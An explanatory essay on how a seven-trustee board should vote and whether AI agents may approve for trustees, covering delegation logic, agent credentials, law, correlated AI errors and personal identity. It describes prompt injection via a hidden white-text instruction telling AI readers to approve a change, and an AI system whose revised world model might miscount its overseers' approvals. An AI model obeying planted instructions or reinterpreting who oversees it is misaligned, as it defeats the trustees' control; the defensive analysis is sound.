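In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson published a voting scheme that lets a voter under pressure hand over a fake credential. The credential seems to work, but the count silently drops any vote cast with it, so a buyer can't be confident that he is paying for a real one.

1. At registration, officials privately give each voter a random secret number, her credential. They put an encrypted copy of it on a public roll.
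2. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential and posts both to a public board, through a channel that hides where they came from.
3. When voting closes, the counting officials remove repeated ballots, keeping one for each credential.
4. They shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots and the roll, so that nobody can follow an entry from before the shuffle to after it.
5. They test whether the credential on each ballot matches one on the roll. The test works on encrypted numbers and reveals only "same" or "different". They discard ballots that match nothing.
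6. They decrypt the remaining choices and publish the total, with proofs that they followed each step.

If a coercer demands a voter's credential, she gives him a made-up number. He votes with it and sees his ballot appear on the board, but he can't tell that the credential fails to match because the ballots are shuffled before they are checked. She votes with her real credential after he leaves. The scheme also undermines vote buying, because if a buyer expects four out of five credentials on offer to be fake, each is worth only a fifth as much to him.

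The scheme works only if her husband was not watching when she registered and she later gets a moment alone, before voting closes, with a device he doesn't control. She also has to lie to him convincingly. Enough of the counting officials must be honest, since a large enough group of them could decrypt the credentials and tell him what she did. The voter who most needs protection may be the least able to meet these conditions. A polling station may serve her better, because officials there can insist that she enters the booth alone.

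The original design also scales poorly, because officials compare every ballot with every entry on the roll. With 20,000 ballots and 20,000 voters, that can mean 400 million comparisons. The scheme depends on accepting ballots with made-up credentials, so anyone can post them, and software could add a million overnight. Later versions need far fewer comparisons.

A voter also has to know that her credential is real, because a dishonest registration machine could give her a fake one without her noticing. TRIP, a registration system that Ford and colleagues published in 2025, lets her tell by the order of steps in a zero-knowledge proof. For her real credential, the machine prints the proof's first number before she picks a challenge from a pile of envelopes. For a fake one, she picks the envelope first, and the machine works backward from the challenge to that number. The finished printouts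 look equally valid, and only she saw the order, which she can't prove to anyone else.

### Why seven trustees should vote openly

A secret ballot suits the 20,000 users, who vote on their own behalf and don't have to explain their votes to anyone. An open roll call suits the trustees because they decide for other people, who have a reason to know how each trustee voted. It also lets a trustee spot an approval forged in her name, whereas a secret ballot might show her only that five people had approved.

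Secrecy would protect the trustees less than it protects a crowd, because a unanimous result reveals every vote and a briber can pay for the outcome without knowing who voted which way. If each of the other six trustees is as likely to approve as not, a trustee's vote is decisive 23 percent of the time, so a promise of money if the change passes gives her a strong reason to approve it. In a two-way election with 20,000 evenly divided voters, one vote is decisive about 0.6 percent of the time, so the same promise gives a voter very little reason to change her vote.

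Fake credentials would not work for seven people either. If the count dropped one ballot out of seven, someone who had just extorted a credential could guess whose ballot it was. The duress PIN on the trustees' signing devices has a similar weakness under a roll call, because the published list would omit the forced approval. The administrator should hold back the list until the registrar has confirmed that the trustee is safe.

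The board should prefer a secret ballot when the trustees have more to fear from one another than from a forger, such as when they elect a chair or vote on removing a colleague. They can meet in one room and write their votes on identical slips of paper. Each trustee watches the others put one slip in the box and then watches the count, so nobody needs a credential.

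## When an AI agent acts for the person

When the trustees drop slips into a box in one room, each can see that the others vote in person. Online, a trustee could leave her vote to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as sending messages, making payments or signing documents. The approval would not be a forgery, because she set up the agent and gave it access, but she might never have read the text it approved.

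### Authors and actors

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes drew the distinctions we need here. He takes his terms from the theater in "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated," Chapter 16 of *Leviathan*. An actor speaks or acts for someone else, as an attorney or deputy does. The author owns the words, meaning he is responsible for them. An actor has authority when the author has commissioned the act.

When representatives make an agreement with someone's authority, it binds that person as if they had made it themselves, but only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further." Anyone who deals with a representative without learning what the commission covers does so at their own risk. If the authority is faked, the agreement binds only the representative, because nobody else authorized it. By this rule, the forged power of attorney in the Fideuram fraud bound the fraudsters and nobody at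 Intesa.

The rule for feigned authority holds only the actor responsible, so it works only if the actor can pay or go to prison. Hobbes allows that a master or an overseer may represent a hospital or a bridge, and adds that inanimate things can't give anyone authority. He does not consider an inanimate thing as the representative. An AI agent that exceeds its authority has no money and can't be imprisoned, so under this rule the loss would fall on whoever relied on it. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a person to answer for the agent.

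### Four ways to use an agent

Suppose an assistant drafts a trustee's explanation of a change, and she reads and signs it. The assistant is only a writing tool here, and both the explanation and the approval are hers, so the administrator can treat her approval like any other. The explanation is a weaker safeguard, though, because it is meant to show that she understood the change, and an assistant can write a good explanation for someone who didn't.

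A person can authorize an AI agent to sign for them within set limits. Maria Rossi, one of the trustees, might tell her agent to approve any change that only renews an existing software subscription at last year's price. She is responsible for the renewals it approves, even though she hasn't seen them, but not for a new subscription it approves. The agent's signature looks the same in both cases, so the administrator also has to see the limits she set.

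A third kind of agent has Rossi's past votes, speeches and emails, and approves whatever it predicts she would approve. If she told it to do this, she gave it a very broad commission. If she didn't, it has no authority even when its predictions are correct, just as the assistant who logged in under a trustee's name at noon had none despite knowing what the trustee wanted. Whether a good enough model of Rossi could be Rossi is a separate question about personal identity.

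Overall accuracy figures for such an agent can mislead. Suppose 90 of every 100 votes are routine and 10 are contested. An agent that correctly predicts 99 percent of her routine votes and 59 percent of her contested ones is right 95 percent of the time overall, but it does little better than chance on the contested votes, where her judgment matters most.

Even if Rossi were in a coma, predicting Rossi's decision would not help an administrator who needs five approvals this week. Hobbes lets guardians act for people who lack the use of reason, but those people count as authors only if they later recover and judge the guardians' acts reasonable, so Rossi's approval would depend on Rossi doing both.

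Finally, Rossi might send an avatar to a meeting. If it reads out a statement that she has checked word for word, she is the author of that statement. If it composes its own answers, as the avatars of Anwar Ibrahim and Jeremy Allaire do, she has approved its speaking for her but not what it says. For example, she might ask it to explain her objections to a change. If a colleague then asks whether she would accept a lower spending limit and the avatar answers "yes", it is now bargaining for her, and her colleagues may reasonably believe its answer.

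Meetings create another difficulty, because most assistants are built to take input from one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants in situations that involve other people. One problem it describes is that an assistant can treat a third party's speech as its owner's input. If an avatar attending a meeting for its owner could also file votes, a sponsor who announced "so we all approve" might trigger a vote. An avatar that attends meetings should therefore have no access to its owner's signing key.

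### The logic of "speaks for"

The administrator needs to know whether "Rossi approved this" follows from "the agent signed this". Lampson, Abadi and colleagues developed a logic for such inferences while building a secure computer network, and described it in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). Its principals, the parties that can make statements, include people, machines and cryptographic keys. One principal "speaks for" another if we may treat any statement by the first as a statement by the second.

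Most of the reasoning relies on two rules. The speaks-for rule applies the definition, so if A speaks for B and A says something, then B says it. The handoff rule lets a principal appoint a representative. If B says that A speaks for B, then A does. Both rules have versions limited to certain statements.

Suppose Rossi has signed a delegation that covers subscription renewals until June 30. Her agent then signs an approval of change 12.

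| Line | Statement | Why the administrator accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rossi's key speaks for Rossi | The registrar enrolled it |
| 2 | Rossi's key says: "The agent's key speaks for Rossi on renewals until June 30" | The signature on the delegation passes |
| 3 | The agent's key says: "Approve change 12" | The signature on the approval passes |
| 4 | Change 12 is a renewal, and today is June 10 | The administrator reads the change and checks the date |
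| 5 | Rossi says: "The agent's key speaks for Rossi on renewals until June 30" | Lines 1 and 2, speaks-for rule |
| 6 | The agent's key speaks for Rossi on renewals until June 30 | Line 5, handoff rule |
| 7 | Rossi says: "Approve change 12" | Lines 3, 4 and 6, speaks-for rule |

Line 7 means that others may proceed as though Rossi had said those words, whether or not she did. This is close to what Hobbes meant by owning an actor's words. As Lampson and colleagues explain, a principal may "say" something in this sense without being present or ever having seen the statement.

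### Where the derivation breaks

If the approval arrives on July 3, line 4 is false and line 7 does not follow. Early withdrawal is harder to handle. If Rossi changes her mind on June 8, her signature on the delegation still passes the check, and an administrator who has not heard from her will accept line 2. Lampson and colleagues address this by making delegations expire after a short time, such as 30 minutes, so that the representative must keep asking for renewal. They also suggest requiring two sources to agree. For example, Rossi could sign a three-month delegation in person, and a server could confirm each day that she has not withdrawn it. An attacker who took over the server could delay her withdrawal but could not create a delegation.

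A delegation may be broader than the person intended or broader than the rules allow. Suppose Rossi signs "on all changes" when she meant only renewals. Every line of the derivation still holds, because line 2 correctly records what she signed, but what she signed isn't what she meant. If instead the trustees' rules don't allow her to hand over her vote, the derivation stops at line 6. Lampson and colleagues note that the general handoff rule is too powerful and that it is better to accept only some instances of it. In this logic, asking whether a trustee may delegate her approval means asking whether the administrator should accept the handoff rule for approvals.

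Suppose the sponsor of change 12 has hidden a sentence in the file, in white text on a white page, telling AI readers to approve. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, count it among the main reasons for limiting what an agent can do, since an agent reads untrusted material and acts on it. If Rossi's agent obeys the hidden sentence and change 12 really is a renewal, no line fails, because the agent's key did sign and Rossi did delegate.

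The logic does help to locate the fault, because it distinguishes making a statement from quoting one. If the agent reported "the document says to approve," the administrator could conclude at most that "Rossi says that the document says to approve." Concluding "Rossi says to approve" would require the document to speak for Rossi, and nobody gave it that power. The steered agent turns the quotation into its own statement before line 3, and the administrator sees only the signed result.

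Lampson and colleagues describe a fuller form of delegation that still identifies the agent. Rossi signs a grant, the agent signs to accept it, and the agent's later statements are attributed to "the agent for Rossi" instead of to Rossi. A rule can then accept statements from one and refuse them from the other. In the shorter derivation, the agent no longer appears by line 7, so the roll call would show an ordinary approval by Rossi.

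### What current designs prove

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies an AI agent, its user and its permissions. An online service can use the credential to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts, such as permission to read their calendar.

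The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video and suggests a diagnosis without it. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

Ibrahim and Li object that the contents of such credentials stay fixed after they are issued, while circumstances change and agents pass tasks to other agents. They propose that the service check the whole chain of delegations at each request, along with conditions such as "only inside the company network." They prove that adding these checks preserves an organization's existing access rules, and measure how long the checks take. Neither result shows how well the system would resist an attacker who steers the agent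 without exceeding its permissions.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. A buyer who wants the agent to shop later signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may then complete a purchase that meets them. A separate payment mandate lets the bank and the card network know that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

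A cart mandate is evidence that the buyer's key signed a specific purchase, while an intent mandate is evidence only that it signed the conditions for one. If the buyer asked for two concert tickets under $300, a pair of seats behind a pillar for $299 would satisfy the intent mandate.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe the Authority Protocol, a system from their company, ChainIT, which checks a payment immediately before it goes out. For a payment by an agent, it works roughly like this:

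1. Someone with authority in the organization grants the agent a narrower authority, with permitted purposes, payees, amounts and dates.
2. The agent proposes a payment, and the system computes a hash of its details, including the payer, payee, amount and currency.
3. The system checks the proposal against the authority that is in force at that moment and reserves the money in the budget, so that two simultaneous requests can't spend the same sum.
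4. If the payment falls outside the grant, a person with authority must pass a biometric check and approve that exact hash.
5. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only.

In the design described by Blackburn and colleagues, the agent never holds the keys to the account and "holds no authority of its own." They also point out that people need the same checks, since a finance director may be using a delegation that the company has since amended. The five writers are executives describing their own product, and their paper has no section on testing the design.

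| Design | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' credential | This agent acts for this user and has these permissions | Whether the user would want this particular act |
| Google's cart mandate | The buyer's key approved these items at this price | Whether she read the list |
| Google's intent mandate | The buyer's key approved these conditions | Whether she would have chosen this purchase |
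| Authority Protocol | The grant covered this exact payment when it went out | Whether the organization's records are right, and whether someone steered the agent within its limits |

A cart mandate is the closest model for the trustees because it ties a person's decision to one exact text. Under that model, though, the trustee signs the change herself, and the agent only prepares the text.

### Permissions that get lost on the way

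*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys such mechanisms and finds that a valid credential does not prove that an action is still authorized. Some of its examples involve no attacker.

In one example, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but when the system issues the agent's credential, it shortens the permission to "may send mail." The mail service finds the credential genuine and will deliver anything to anyone, even though each component has done its job. Zhou and Zhang propose checking directly that the credentials make possible only what the user approved. This requires an accurate description of what each tool does, which goes out of date if, say, a tool starts forwarding data to another company.

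Limits can also fail when several agents share them. Suppose an agent with permission to buy one item passes the task to two others, each of which is allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. A retry can have the same result, because the first order may have gone through without a confirmation arriving. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each order a fixed number, so the shop can recognize a repeat. An AI agent may respond to the missing confirmation by changing the order or trying another shop, and then the shop may not recognize the repeat.

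If the user withdraws permission while the order's outcome is unknown, that stops a retry but may not stop the original order. Withdrawing permission also can't recall information the agent has already sent. The trustees' one-week wait would help here, because an approval has no effect until the week is over.

Zhou and Zhang handle planted text by separating evidence from authority. An agent with permission to message Alice may take her address from a trusted directory, since that only fills in a detail. But a document can't authorize the agent to copy in Bob, which would widen the permission. Limiting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, because a "yes" to "is this draft approved for release?" can still cause a leak. The system has to check whether that source may approve releases.

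CaMeL, one of the systems in the survey, builds this separation into the agent. One part plans from the user's request alone, another reads untrusted documents, and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from before any tool may use it. Its designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. With such a design, the hidden sentence in change 12 could not add an "approve" step to the plan. But if Rossi's instruction is "read the change and approve it if it is a renewal", the document is supposed to affect the result, so a false description of the change could still mislead the agent.

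### Who answers for an agent in law

American law treats a software agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14*, 2025). The act's drafters reasoned that the intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They assumed that software would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that could learn and devise new instructions, and left the courts to adapt the law.

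The act gives more protection to people who deal with a machine than to people who use one to act for them. Under section 10, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can undo the order if the seller's software gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A buyer whose own agent orders 1,000 by mistake has no such right and usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

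The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a model law on automated contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide mentions controlling the system's settings and benefiting from the action as signs that someone is that person. A person cannot escape attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

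An optional article 8 makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. That party then can't rely on the action. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in its catalog, and a buyer's agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 10. The order is still the buyer's act, but the supplier can't enforce it. If a stranger planted the instruction and the supplier had no reason to suspect it, article 8 would not help the buyer.

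Singapore's highest court faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known. It found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake, and most of the judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

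These rules give the trustees less certainty than they give traders. The American act covers dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government, but excludes one-sided acts such as making a will. The UNCITRAL model covers only contracts. Its guide distinguishes attribution from liability and leaves in place the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A court could therefore attribute the agent's approval of change 12 to Rossi and still have to decide whether the trustees' rules let her approve it that way.

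### Whether a delegate may delegate

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate. By default, a person chosen for her judgment needs permission from whoever chose her before she can let someone else judge in her place, though she may have a clerk type the letter. A trustee is already an actor in Hobbes's terms. She holds her commission from the outside body that appointed her, so she can't transfer it on her own authority.

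Contract law reaches a similar result by focusing on the person who is owed the work. Ibrahim and Li apply its three roles to AI agents: the delegator hands over a duty, the delegate takes it on, and the obligee is entitled to have it done. A builder can usually send a subcontractor, but a painter who has agreed to paint a portrait can't send a neighbor, because the obligee has a real interest in that painter doing the work.

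The default has many exceptions. An English trustee may delegate her powers by power of attorney for up to a year, but she must notify her fellow trustees and is as liable for the attorney's acts as for her own. Directors of American companies generally may not vote by proxy, though shareholders routinely do. When the US House of Representatives allowed proxy voting during the pandemic, an absent member had to give exact instructions for each vote, so the colleague who cast it had no discretion.

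One argument for letting trustees delegate to an AI agent is that the agent is always available, while trustees fall ill and travel. The agent will also read page 40 as carefully as page 1, and in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the automated checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A ban may also lead trustees to delegate secretly. The administrator couldn't tell from the signature, because a trustee who lets an AI system decide and then signs in person leaves the same signature as one who has thought for a week. If delegation were legal, the administrator would at least know about it.

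However, the appointing body picked seven people partly because they would judge separately, which agents built on one AI model would not do. A forger with a 10 percent chance of fooling each trustee separately would almost never fool at least five of the seven. If he has the same chance of fooling one model that votes for all seven, he succeeds 10 percent of the time, more than 500 times as often. Worse, the model might be the one whose rules are changing, in which case it would be approving its own rules.

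Supervision is another weak point. The English rule works because an attorney has reasons to behave well, and the trustee can monitor the attorney and sue her. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on AI agents, which make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. The trustee would still be answerable for what the agent did, but she might not know what that was until afterward.

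Letting agents approve rule changes when trustees are unavailable would bring only a modest benefit, because five of the seven trustees can usually be reached and few rule changes suffer from a short delay. If renewals are so routine that an agent could approve them, five trustees can pass one rule that permits renewals under stated conditions, which means they make that decision themselves, once and openly. The better rule therefore lets trustees delegate the work surrounding an approval but not the approval itself.

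### A clause for the trustees' rules

The written rules could settle the matter like this:

1. A trustee approves a change only by deciding on its exact text and signing that text herself with her enrolled device.
2. No trustee may let another person or an AI system decide, sign or vote in her place. If she does, the approval is void, even if it matches what she would have decided. She can't validate it afterward, but she may approve the change afresh.
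3. A trustee may use AI systems to search, translate, summarize and draft. She must tell the registrar which ones she used. None of them may be the system whose rules would change, or share its underlying model.
4. An avatar or AI agent may speak for a trustee at a meeting if everyone present knows what it is. Nothing it says counts as an approval.
5. A trustee may authorize an AI agent, for up to 30 days at a time, to withdraw her approval or request a pause. The agent may not pass this power on.
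6. After installation, the independent panel decides whether an approval was void. If fewer than five valid approvals remain, the administrator restores the previous rules.

The second item removes the handoff rule for approvals, so an administrator working through the derivation stops at line 6 whatever the agent's credential contains. The fifth item keeps the rule for withdrawals and pauses. If planted text leads the agent to withdraw an approval, the change is delayed by a few days, and Rossi can cancel the agent's power and approve the change again. The existing limit on pauses covers her agent's requests as well as her own.

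The clause is hard to enforce against a trustee who asks an AI system how to vote and then votes that way. Her private meeting with the registrar gives some protection, because she has to explain the change in her own words, without an assistant. A trustee who had learned the system's reasons well enough to defend them under questioning would pass, but it is hard to say how she would differ from one who had taken good advice.

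## What the tests assume about persons

A signature cannot show whether a trustee formed her own view of a change or took it from an AI adviser. The tests also rest on simpler assumptions about her. The administrator assumes that Maria Rossi is one person with one body, that she holds her own key and judges for herself, and that she will still be the person the registrar enrolled when she signs ten years later. People rarely write these assumptions into rules because they have seldom had reason to doubt them.

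| Test | What it assumes | A case where the assumption fails | Live or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic, such as a signature | One person alone controls the secret | Several people share or rent a key | Live |
| Procedural, such as a second approver or a quorum | Separate people judge independently | All seven trustees rely on one AI adviser | Live |
| Presence-based, such as a visit to the registrar | Each person has one body, in one place | Someone makes an exact copy of a trustee | Hypothetical for people, routine for software |
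| All of them, years after enrolment | The person is the same and still competent | A trustee develops dementia, or a predictive model answers for her | Dementia is live, and the models are at the prototype stage |

### One key, several users

Sharing a key used to be risky for both parties. If Rossi rented hers to a briber, he might keep a copy, or she might take his money and cast her own vote anyway. The designers of the Idena network relied on this distrust to discourage people from selling their accounts.

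*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a working system that removes the risk. A program in protected hardware, rather than the owner or the renter, holds the key and enforces their agreement about who may sign what, and when. People who don't trust one another can then rent, share or pool keys, while outsiders see only ordinary valid signatures. The researchers used the system to show how someone could buy votes in blockchain organizations.

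They also describe a defense called "complete knowledge", a proof that one party knows the key outright and can use it without restriction. A renter then has no protection against being cheated, so renting becomes unattractive again. But that party can still give her sister a copy, so the proof doesn't show that only one person has the key.

The trustees can't use this defense, because their devices never reveal the private keys, even to them. The registrar handed out the devices and watched each one sign, which makes a hidden rental program unlikely. Rossi could still lend out her device and PIN. The private meeting before each vote is better protection, because a briber would need Rossi herself to turn up and explain the change.

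### Seven trustees and one adviser

A quorum protects against mistakes only if the members don't all make the same ones. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If the errors of n people all have correlation r with one another, the average of their judgments is worth as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

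independent judgments.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The formula gives 10/2.89, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors. The most accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Giving each trustee an AI adviser from a different company would therefore help less than one might hope.

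*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) found a much higher correlation of 0.77 when three older models forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. At that level, seven advisers would be worth 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human figure comes from other research. The measure also exaggerates dependence, because two forecasters who always answer "50 percent" miss by the same amount every time, even if they work independently.

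People who consult a model don't necessarily adopt its errors. Spiro also found no clear sign, across 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, that human forecasts had moved toward the models' views beyond a shared movement toward the truth. But these forecasters were skilled and did better than the models, and the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

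The trustees can protect themselves without knowing the exact correlation. For each change, the registrar could draw three trustees by lot to study the text without any AI help. Only four trustees would then have used an adviser, so any five approvals would include at least one from a trustee who had not. A trustee drawn by lot might still cheat by using AI, but she would have to do so deliberately.

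### The same person, years later

John Locke discussed what makes someone the same person over time in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He distinguished a "man", a living human body, from a "person", a thinking being that can be aware of itself at different times. If a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, moved into a cobbler's body, Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. He called "person" a "forensic" term because we use it to decide who answers for an act.

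Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that memory fades. An old general may remember capturing a flag as a young officer but have forgotten a beating he got as a boy, which the officer still remembered. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is a contradiction.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) answers this by linking the general to the boy through the stages of life between them. The general does not remember being beaten as a boy, but each stage of his life shares many memories, intentions and traits with the one before. Parfit called the direct links "connectedness" and the overlapping chains of these links "continuity". Connectedness comes in degrees, so a person may have only weak direct links to her self of 40 years ago.

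One of Parfit's examples resembles the administrator's problem. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document to do this, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

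A wife can think this way about a husband she knows well, but an administrator can't measure how much of the younger Rossi is left. The trustees' rule should therefore use Locke's idea of a "man" and give the seat to the living human being the registrar enrolled, whose face and fingerprints can be checked. Rossi may withdraw an approval before installation, whatever her younger self promised. A separate check should establish whether she is still competent.

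### A trustee with dementia

Suppose Rossi develops dementia eight years after enrolment. Her fingerprints match, she remembers her PIN, and her colleagues recognize her. Every test identifies her correctly, and she is still the trustee, but she can no longer follow a four-page rule change.

A rule meant to last has to allow for trustees losing capacity. If each of the seven had a 2 percent chance per year of losing it through dementia, a stroke or an accident, there would be a 76 percent chance of at least one losing it within ten years. Checking capacity at each signing protects individual votes, but somebody must also decide when to replace a trustee who has lost it.

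Her colleagues shouldn't decide, because four trustees who wanted a fifth vote could declare an opponent confused. She shouldn't be the only judge either, since people with dementia often don't notice their own decline. Two doctors with no connection to the trustees could examine her and report to the appointing body. An eccentric vote alone shouldn't trigger an examination, or trustees would learn to vote with the majority.

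### A model that predicts what she would have chosen

Doctors face a related problem when a patient is unable to make treatment decisions. In many countries, relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues put their accuracy at 68 percent. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as barely better than chance when the medically better option is unclear.

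They propose a predictor, P4 for short, which would be a language model with extra training on the patient's own emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers. They describe it as a kind of "digital psychological twin". Relatives with legal authority would decide how to use its predictions.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics, noting that a similar prototype has since reached up to 70.6 percent accuracy and that two of those critics, Starke and Jox, helped build it. At that accuracy, if the prototype predicts acceptances and refusals equally well, it is 2.4 times as likely to predict "yes" when the patient would have agreed as when she would have refused (0.706/0.294). A worried family might value that prediction, but it is weak evidence of a decision. Earp and colleagues acknowledge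 that such models can be sensitive to how a question is worded. They add that nobody can fully check a prediction, because a patient who recovers may have changed her mind or may, in some cases, not be the same person as before.

Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages reveal what she wanted, relatives should read them directly, because training a model on them removes the date, the listener and any hint that she was joking. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing and presents the result in her style. Marchegiani would rather have a search tool that quotes the patient's relevant statements with their dates and sources. The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since many small hints may together reveal a preference that no single message does. Still, a family can judge a dated quotation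 for itself, which it can't do with a pattern inside a model.

The case for using such a model is much weaker for a trustee than for a patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes what the patient would have decided from the claim that her treatment should match that decision. Someone has to decide about a patient's feeding tube, because leaving it in is also a decision. But nobody has to cast Rossi's vote, because six other trustees can vote and the appointing body can fill her seat.

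The predictor also isn't the same person as Rossi. Locke would require it to be conscious of her past acts as its own, and Parfit would require a continuous chain of her memories, intentions and character. A model trained on her emails may reproduce many of her opinions and much of her style, but that is a small part of what either philosopher required.

### Two trustees with one past

Parfit also imagined a machine that scans a traveler on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If the machine fails to destroy the original, there are two people with the same memories and character, and they can't both be the one person who entered it. Parfit argued that we don't need to find out which of them is the traveler, because both have the psychological links that make survival worth caring about.

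That may comfort the traveler, but the administrator still has to count votes. If the machine copied Rossi, both women would know her PIN and code words, pass the registrar's questions, and sincerely say they were Maria Rossi. If each copy got a vote, a faction could win by copying one loyal trustee four times. Copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, at least at first, so five of them would give little more protection than one.

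If a woman who holds a seat were copied, the original would have the better claim to it under a rule based on the living body, provided someone watched her throughout. If nobody did, the seat should stay suspended until the appointing body chooses one of the two women or neither. No one can copy a human being, and nothing suggests anyone will soon. The nearest thing today is an identical twin, who might pass a face check but has different fingerprints.

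*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. It distinguishes tying each AI action to a responsible human from telling AI agents apart so that the law can reward or punish the right one. As a solution, it proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. The corporation could own property and make contracts, but the law would recognize an action as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate.

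This does not require anyone to decide how many AIs are inside the corporation, because only the certificate matters. The trustees can treat agents the same way. Rossi's agent, for example, may withdraw approvals for her. If five copies of it withdraw the same approval, the administrator records one withdrawal. But the certificate is a secret, like a trustee's key, so it needs the same protection against sharing and renting.

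### When the system's model of the world changes

Like the administrator, an AI system that follows the rule "five of seven trustees must approve" has to interpret the word "trustee", so it needs some representation of what a trustee is. It might start with a simple one, in which each trustee is one name, one body and one key. Later training might replace this with a model that represents the body, the memories, the legal office and the keyholder separately. The rule's wording would be the same, but nothing in the new model would exactly match "trustee".

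de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If the designers define the agent's goal in terms of that model and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly separate objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

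De Blanc's solution translates each state of the new model back into the old one. If φ is this translation and U gives each old state its value, then the value of a new state is U(φ(state)). To find a good φ, de Blanc also uses a second translation in the opposite direction. The agent should be able to translate a situation into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as it would have in the model it started with. Both models should also predict nearly the same observations. A computer searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

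De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to the old second and third places. The agent keeps its goal, because the right end is still worth 1 and everywhere else 0.

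The goal survives the translation because it concerns an end position. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would make the new middle place worth about 0.5. Half values like this would be dangerous in a vote. Suppose four trustees have clearly approved a change, and two more approvals each have an even chance of counting, perhaps because those trustees may have lost capacity. Adding the expected values gives five approvals, but if the two doubts are independent, there is a one in four chance that only four count.

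De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large models. It also matches the models by what they predict, which may have little to do with why people wrote the rule. No published case shows an AI system losing track of who its overseers are in this way, so the full crisis is hypothetical. Milder versions are ordinary, such as when new software lists accounts instead of people and one trustee has two accounts.

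### The letter, the purpose or a question

Suppose five trustees consult the same AI adviser and then approve a change that sharply limits what the AI system may spend. The system's latest model groups decisions by their source, so it represents the five approvals as one decision.
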